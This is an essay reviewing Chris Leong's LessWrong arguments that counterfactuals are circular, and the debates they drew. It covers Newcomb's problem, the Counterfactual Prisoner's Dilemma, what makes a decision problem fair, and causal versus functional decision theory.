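The calculation isn't circular. It has a definite beginning and end, and a computer can carry it out without an account of what possibility is. This should convince anyone who thinks counterfactuals are too mysterious to compute.

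One of Leong's two replies to proposals of this kind was that Pearl's approach is rooted in causal decision theory, which most people on LessWrong reject because of Newcomb's problem. This reply isn't strong, because people can use Pearl's tools without accepting the theory. Another commenter in the thread had given a talk on using causal graphs to solve problems like Newcomb's, and credited the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn with a similar idea in 2012. FDT also uses Pearl's "do" operator.

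The other reply was that an account can depend on counterfactuals without mentioning them. In 2021 a reader named JBlack had described a counterfactual as whatever a model outputs when given an input that nobody observed, which makes it nearly the same thing as a prediction. Leong answered that a predictive model needs counterfactuals as well. Another commenter disagreed, arguing that prediction and counterfactual reasoning share a mechanism that is neutral between them, since a program computes the output for a given input in the same way whether that input lies in the future or never happened. Leong's reply risks making the claim impossible to test, because if every "if" counts as a hidden counterfactual, no account could avoid them.

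Darmani's example gives Leong a better argument. Suppose the dealer switches hands on a whim, depending on which number Mary calls. If she had called 4, the roll would have been different. Her loss then tells us nothing about how she would have done with that call, and her chance goes back to 1/2. Darmani points out that we could send a thousand Marys to different tables, tell each of them what to play, and still not know from their records which dealers switch hands.

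So before applying the three steps, we have to decide whether the roll would have stayed the same. At a casino, we could at least watch the dealer's hands for evidence. In Newcomb's problem, we have to decide whether the prediction stays the same when the choice changes. CDT and FDT disagree about this, and the three steps can't justify either answer because they take one as an input.

### Whether it is really a question about decisions

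Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, thought Leong was taking the wrong approach. On his account, the brain builds a model of the world, and counterfactual reasoning is a family of operations on that model, using the same machinery as imagination. Suppose someone tells you that there is a rainbow-coloured tree somewhere and asks whether its leaves are green. Your knowledge of cartoons suggests rainbow leaves, while your knowledge of photosynthesis suggests green ones. Your answer depends on which influences you more, and no general theory of counterfactuals would help you choose.

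Byrnes thinks people who disagree about Newcomb's problem are likewise running the same machinery on different ideas about free will and the predictor. So to learn which counterfactuals an agent should use when it makes decisions, we should ask decision theorists.

Psychological research gives some support to the descriptive half of this. *Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition* (Gerstenberg, 2024) describes people as intervening on a mental model of the world and simulating what follows. Gerstenberg's model predicts people's causal judgments about colliding objects. This is evidence about how people reason, but Leong mainly wanted to know how we should reason.

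Leong replied that CDT's counterfactuals only carry a change forwards in time, while FDT's can also carry it backwards, which looks like more than a difference in beliefs about predictors. Leong also saw no need for a clear distinction between good counterfactual reasoning and good reasoning in general. If there isn't one, we might learn about both by studying counterfactuals.

Byrnes may well be right about where the question belongs, but it still needs an answer. A decision theorist who recommends one kind of counterfactual has to explain why. If the explanation is that agents who use that kind do better, the 2021 argument applies again.

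Koen Holtman, who has written an explanation of Pearl's counterfactuals, rejected Newcomb's problem as a test of decision theories. He suspected that most people on LessWrong did too but don't post about it. This objection applies more to Leong's motive than to the argument. Leong wants new counterfactuals because the old ones fail in Newcomb's problem, but the circularity Leong described in June 2021 doesn't involve a predictor. Leong told Holtman that someone who rejects the problem could still write an entry on whether counterfactuals are circular.

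Leong had treated ending at a point with no further justification as worse than reasoning in a circle. Holtman considers such points a good thing in a mathematical system, a physical theory or a whole theory of knowledge, provided that people identify them clearly. Philosophers have proposed several. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Marc Lange analyses laws of nature in terms of counterfactuals, while Tim Maudlin analyses counterfactuals in terms of laws. Holding both views would be circular, but each philosopher avoids the circle by taking one of the two as basic. Leong needs a reason to prefer circular justification to such a stopping point, and the comparison in the 2021 post is too brief to give one.

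### Telling good circles from bad ones

One of the commenter TAG's two objections was that a category can be basic without applying to itself. Even if we can't reason without the notion of possibility, it doesn't follow that we must explain possibility in terms of possibility. This counts against the stronger claim in the prize announcement but not against the 2021 argument, where the circularity comes from how we compare tools rather than from how basic they are.

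TAG's other objection was that something has to distinguish good circular arguments from bad ones. As a comment on the 2021 post pointed out, "You owe me £1,000 because you owe me £1,000" is a circular argument, and it would persuade nobody to pay. There are endlessly many such arguments, and we reject nearly all of them.

Yudkowsky's essay tries to distinguish useful circular reasoning from useless circular reasoning. He imagines a sheet of paper stating that everything on it is true and that a helium atom has a mass of 20 grams. Believing the sheet would be circular and also useless, because we have no explanation of how the writing came to match the atom. We do have such an explanation for our habit of expecting the future to resemble the past, because natural selection would have quickly removed brains that were badly unsuited to reasoning. Leong appeals to evolution in a similar way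 to defend counterfactuals.

One reader of the essay, following a suggestion of Demski's, restated the difference as a rule that we may use a method to check whether it works, but may not take "the method works" as a premise. This rules out the sheet of paper and the £1,000, but not another of Yudkowsky's examples, a species that expects whatever has happened most often to stop happening. Asked why they stick to a rule that has always failed them, these creatures answer that it has never worked before. They are using their method to check their method, just as we do. To explain what is wrong with them, we have to appeal to evolution and to what has worked for us, which relies on our own method again. Yudkowsky accepts this. For counterfactuals, it means the story about evolution can reassure people who already reason roughly as we do, but can't settle a dispute between agents A and B.

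Gordon Worley accepted the circle but denied that it had much to do with counterfactuals. We need a criterion to tell which of our beliefs count as knowledge, but we already need some knowledge to tell whether the criterion is good. Philosophers call this the problem of the criterion, and it affects every belief. Worley's practical solution is to stop asking for justification once we know enough for our purposes. On this view, Davis's answer works for making decisions because it doesn't go deep enough to reach the circle.

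Leong replied that other concepts, such as probability, might be circular in the same way, but that counterfactuals are a special case because they turn up everywhere. Our understanding of chairs doesn't seem circular in quite the same sense. That may be true, but Worley's objection still makes the result less useful. If all justification is circular, the circularity affects CDT and FDT equally, so knowing about it gives us no reason to choose one over the other.

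A year after the 2021 post, Leong found an example of circular reasoning about counterfactuals that seemed productive. *Getting Unstuck on Counterfactuals* discusses Casper's argument, in which an agent outside the universe uses CDT to choose the source code for an agent inside it. In Newcomb's problem, the code comes before the prediction and causes it, so even under CDT a full box is an effect of installing code that takes one box. CDT therefore recommends FDT for the agent inside.

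This looks self-defeating, because we end up relying on a theory we have just decided to replace. Leong sees it as a step towards reflective equilibrium, the state we reach by adjusting our principles and judgments until they support one another. We have to start reasoning from somewhere, and we may use our starting point to find something better. Leong presents this only as a plausible way to handle the circularity. The approach does at least show that we can use a method to evaluate itself and find reason to change it, which neither agent in the fountain example managed. But Leong considers only one starting point. If agents who started with other theories did not arrive at FDT, we would still need a reason to prefer our starting point.

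## What a decision theory should be judged by

To prefer one starting point to another, we would have to score the agents who start from each, and their scores depend on which problems we give them. Some problems don't test reasoning. Leong's example is a problem that rewards an "alphabetical decision theorist", who always picks the option that comes first in the alphabet, and punishes every other type of agent. Agents that follow CDT or FDT both lose, however well they reason.

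### Fair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares exclude such cases by considering only fair problems, in which the outcome depends on what the agent does or would do, and not on how it decides. They count Newcomb's problem as fair because the predictor responds only to how many boxes the agent will take. They claim that FDT does at least as well as CDT and evidential decision theory on every fair problem, if the agent's beliefs are accurate.

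Schwarz replied that this varies with the meaning of "depends". A defender of CDT can call Newcomb's problem unfair, because the payoff also depends on what is already in box B, which the agent can't control. A defender of evidential decision theory can take "depends" to be about evidence, and by that standard their theory often beats FDT. So we would have to settle much of the disagreement about what counts as fair before we could use fairness to choose between the theories.

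Leong thinks the usual definition is also too narrow, since a problem can reward a program's running time as well as its output without seeming rigged. Here is an example with invented payoffs:

| | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|
| Finish within one second | $10 | $50 |
| Finish later | $30 | $20 |

A program that can work out all four payoffs in a fifth of a second will output B immediately and collect $50. If a late answer paid the most, the program could wait. It can get the best payoff however we arrange the payoffs, so Leong counts the problem as fair, to a first approximation. A program that takes two seconds to compare the options misses the $50 and gets only $30.

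In practice, a program that handles many kinds of problem will probably take longer over each one. It may also take time to check its calculations or examine its philosophical assumptions. Leong therefore suggests that fairness can come in degrees, depending on how much extra processing a program can do before it has to answer.

This extension seems sensible, but it may no longer exclude the alphabetical problem. A program could recognise that problem and choose alphabetically only in that case. If that is enough to collect the reward, some program wins, and the problem would be fair by Leong's test.

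It can also be hard to tell whether two agents face the same problem. *99LDT x 1CDT oneshot PD tournament as arguable counterexample* (Yudkowsky, 2016) discusses a prisoner's dilemma tournament proposed by Wei Dai, another writer on decision theory. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Dai's tournament has one CDT agent and 99 agents that follow logical decision theory (LDT), the family of theories that includes FDT. No agent can see another's code.

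Suppose 99 LDT agents and one CDT agent each play every other agent once. Two cooperators get $2 each, two defectors get $1 each, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets $3 while the cooperator gets nothing. The LDT agents all reason alike, so they cooperate. Each gets 98 × $2 = $196, less than the CDT agent, which defects every time and gets 99 × $3 = $297. But an LDT agent couldn't improve its score by defecting, because the other 98 would defect too and each would get 99 × $1 = $99.

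Yudkowsky answers with an example in which a $20 bill is lying in the street. Two days ago Omega, a perfect predictor, bombed an orphanage if it predicted that the LDT algorithm would output the decision to pick up the bill. A CDT agent's choice has no such link to the bombing, so it can take the $20. It ends up richer, but hardly because it reasons better. Similarly, the CDT agent's choice in the tournament isn't linked to the choices of 98 other players. This is a good reply for LDT, though a defender of CDT won't accept that the link changes which problem the agent faces.

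### The Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma

Leong's test case starts from Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega tosses a fair coin, it lands tails, and Omega asks you for $100. If it had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if you are someone who pays on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950. After the coin lands tails, paying only costs you $100. Many people refuse because they know the coin didn't land heads and see no reason to care about a world where it did.

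In 2019 Leong published a symmetric version, which another LessWrong contributor, cousin_it, had thought of independently. *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner’s Dilemma* restates it. Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands. It then pays $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid had the coin landed the other way. There are four policies:

| Policy | Result on heads | Result on tails |
|---|---|---|
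| Always pay | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay only on heads | −$100 | $10,000 |
| Pay only on tails | $10,000 | −$100 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |

Suppose the coin lands heads and you treat what you would have done on tails as settled. Refusing saves you $100 whatever you would have done on tails, so you refuse. The same reasoning makes you refuse on tails, so you get nothing either way, while someone who always pays gets $9,900 either way. Policies that pay on only one side can win slightly more, but they average $4,950. Leong argues that ignoring the world where the coin landed differently can make you worse off in the world you are in.

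One reader objected that this adds nothing to Newcomb's problem. You reason in much the same way whether the coin lands heads or tails, so if you pay, you would also have paid had it landed the other way, and Omega will have predicted that. You collect $10,000 in the real world and don't need to care about any other. Nesov's Counterfactual Mugging is different because paying helps only a version of you that doesn't exist. On this view, it is consistent to pay in Leong's problem and refuse in Counterfactual Mugging.

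Leong had wanted to erase the agent's knowledge of how it decides, so that it could consider paying on one side only. Leong accepted the objection and suggested breaking the symmetry by having Omega ask for $200 on tails. Someone who decides consistently might then pay on one side and refuse on the other. This change probably doesn't help much. The reader had pointed out that twins who reason alike will still make the same choice if one sits in a green room and the other in a blue one. With $10,000 at stake, the difference between $100 and $200 may be just as irrelevant to the choice.

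In the refined version, Omega tosses the coin, predicts what you would have done had it landed the other way, and seals the prediction in an envelope. It explains all this and asks you for $1. After you decide, it opens the envelope and does $1 million of damage to you if it predicted that you wouldn't have paid. Someone who always pays loses $1, and someone who always refuses loses $1 million.

Leong aims this at what some call decision-theoretic consequentialism, the view that once you observe something, you should stop caring about possible worlds where you would have observed something else. One commenter would happily refuse, arguing that the other outcome of the coin toss doesn't exist, so nobody in it can be harmed. Another replied that the envelope does exist. By announcing that they would refuse, the first commenter had told Omega what to write in it. This reply answers the first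 commenter, but it makes the envelope work just like box B in Newcomb's problem, so the earlier objection still applies.

### Whose measure of success

When a reader of the refined version asked whether an updateless theory would always do at least as well as CDT, Leong replied that the question was underspecified until someone chose a domain of problems. Caspar Oesterheld, who works on decision theory, argues that there is no agreed way to measure which theory does better even on a single problem. He suggests that finding such a measure may be "decision theory-complete", meaning that settling on one is probably as hard as settling on a decision theory.

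Newcomb's problem shows that choosing the measure more or less chooses the theory. One-boxing wins if we compare the average winnings of people who take one box with those of people who take both, but an agent following evidential decision theory already maximises average winnings. Two-boxing wins if we ask how much each person would have gained by choosing differently with the boxes already filled, which is the comparison CDT already uses.

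*Decision Theory Anti-realism* concludes that there is probably no fact about which theory is best. The post describes a "Floating Decision Theory" that advises people falling from the Empire State Building to float down. Floating would have the better outcome, but nobody can choose it. A perfectly predictable agent can't take a different number of boxes either, so we have to specify what we are imagining when we ask how it would do if it did. If a miracle overrides the agent's program at the moment of choice, the prediction may be wrong and two-boxing pays more. If the miracle happens when someone writes the program, the predictor can take the new program into account, and one-boxing pays more.

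A commenter compared this with chemistry before anyone knew about elements and molecules. People then had several ways of classifying materials, each useful for something, and might have concluded that none was best. Another commenter replied that the comparison works only if decision theory has a practical purpose, as chemistry did in making useful materials, and that most debates about decision theory don't seem to be about what would be useful.

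Judging decision theories by a tournament in a simulated world of predictors, twins and stranded hitchhikers, as some people would, requires deciding how often each problem comes up. Leong's 2021 argument has the same difficulty with deciding which possible worlds to count.

### The prize-winning entry

The winner of Leong's prize, *Some thoughts on “The Nature of Counterfactuals”*, tries to get a standard from causality itself. Tailcalled thinks that causality is real and that counterfactuals are made up. The laws of physics work almost equally well in both directions of time, so they don't by themselves show that the past produces the future. For that, Tailcalled appeals to entropy, roughly a measure of disorder. Our universe began in a very orderly state and has become less orderly since. Very few of the histories that the laws allow look like this, so a universe that started from its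 end state, or from a history picked at random, would almost certainly look different. Tailcalled sees counterfactuals as altered copies of a causal system, which people make because they are convenient for asking questions about it.

Next, tailcalled considers someone who is about to deploy an AI and wants to know what code to enter. Take two programs that differ only in that the first follows CDT in some decisions where the second doesn't. The argument that the first is better goes like this:

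1. The program affects the world only through its outputs.
2. In each decision where the programs differ, the first gives the output with the highest expected utility, because that is what CDT selects.
3. So deploying the first program has higher expected utility, and the best program acts as CDT advises throughout.

This depends on three assumptions, and tailcalled says none of them is realistic. The first is a strict boundary between the program and the world. If the code is in a public repository, other agents can read it and predict what it will do, which brings back problems like Newcomb's, where CDT fails. The second is unlimited computation. Following CDT exactly takes so much computation that perhaps no two real programs differ in the required way. The third is that whoever chooses the code cares only about the consequences of deploying it. A programmer who also cared how the AI reasons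 could reasonably choose a program with slightly worse results.

The boundary matters most for the dispute with FDT. Without predictors or copies, FDT generally gives the same advice as CDT, so the argument supports both theories equally. Tailcalled acknowledges in a footnote that the best program could follow a different theory, as long as it always acted as CDT would. Tailcalled expects a leaky boundary to lead to some variant of CDT, but doesn't work out which.

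The entry then replaces the programmer with evolution. Evolution produces many organisms with slightly different DNA, and some reproduce more than others. These organisms are all real, so comparing them doesn't require imagining what would have happened to an organism with different genes. Instead of saying that agents do better by reasoning causally, we can say that agents who reason causally "replicate more and so become the more common kind", which describes what happened without using a counterfactual. Tailcalled finds it more enlightening to add that they became common because of how they reason, but concedes that this may bring back Leong's circularity.

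The description alone doesn't tell us how to choose. Evolution scores agents by how much they reproduce in the environments that happened to exist, and we would need a further argument for using that score. A commenter objected more broadly that deciding whether one decision theory outperforms another is already "decision-theory complete" (Oesterheld's phrase), so the comparison is circular. This is fair with respect to the programmer, since step 3 scores programs by the causal effects of deploying them. But tailcalled had claimed only that part of the justification could be less circular, and the argument does show that someone who already reasons causally about what to deploy has a reason to deploy something that acts the same way. Leong repeated the circularity claim in July 2022, with a footnote directing readers to the entry as a criticism of it.

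### When the predictor makes its prediction

In that July post, *Getting Unstuck on Counterfactuals*, Leong interprets Casper's argument as a step towards reflective equilibrium. Casper's agent outside the universe does the same job as tailcalled's programmer, and both use CDT to choose code. But Casper's agent chooses FDT, because the universe contains predictors who respond to the code.

This result depends on the programmer installing the code before the prediction. Schwarz considers it uncontroversial that anyone who can commit to one-boxing before the prediction should. But he adds that such a commitment turns your future self into an automaton that carries out a plan instead of making a decision. So a defender of CDT can install one-boxing code and still hold that two-boxing is the rational choice for anyone free to choose.

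Suppose that the predictor filled box B yesterday, after studying how the programmer thinks, and the programmer writes the code today. CDT now favours two-boxing code, just as it favours taking both boxes in the original problem. An FDT programmer would still install one-boxing code, because yesterday's prediction depended on the same procedure the programmer uses now. So a CDT programmer inside the world doesn't quite end up with FDT, but with code that takes one box when the prediction comes after installation and both boxes when it came before. Casper avoids this by putting the programmer outside the universe, so the choice of code comes before everything in it.

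In a discussion with Casper, Leong recognized that this needs defending, because we know that nobody is choosing our code from outside the universe and it is unclear why we should care what such a person would choose. Leong tentatively answered with an analogy to programming a robot before sending it out to face many situations. The analogy is reasonable for a designer, but less so for an agent that already exists and has to deal with predictions people have already made about it.

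It also affects what we can learn from the example about Leong's 2021 argument. CDT's standard doesn't change in Casper's case, although the case looks like an exception to the pattern of agents A and B, who each preferred their own policy. The programmer scores every program by the causal effects of installing it, and FDT scores highest. Once the prediction has been made, the same standard recommends two-boxing. Reaching FDT from there would require changing how we score programs, and nothing in CDT justifies that change.

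Casper doubted that any worthwhile decision theory always recommends itself, since we can imagine a mind reader who destroys anyone who uses that theory. Leong agreed, and admitted assuming too quickly that the theory outside the universe should match the one inside. But Leong still saw a reason to want them to match, because we make the decision to rely on the outside view from inside the universe.

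Many of the posts Leong published between April 2024 and July 2025 were about wise AI or helping people get into AI safety, and none was mainly about decision theory. The refined dilemma probably came later, which suggests that Leong hasn't given up the subject.
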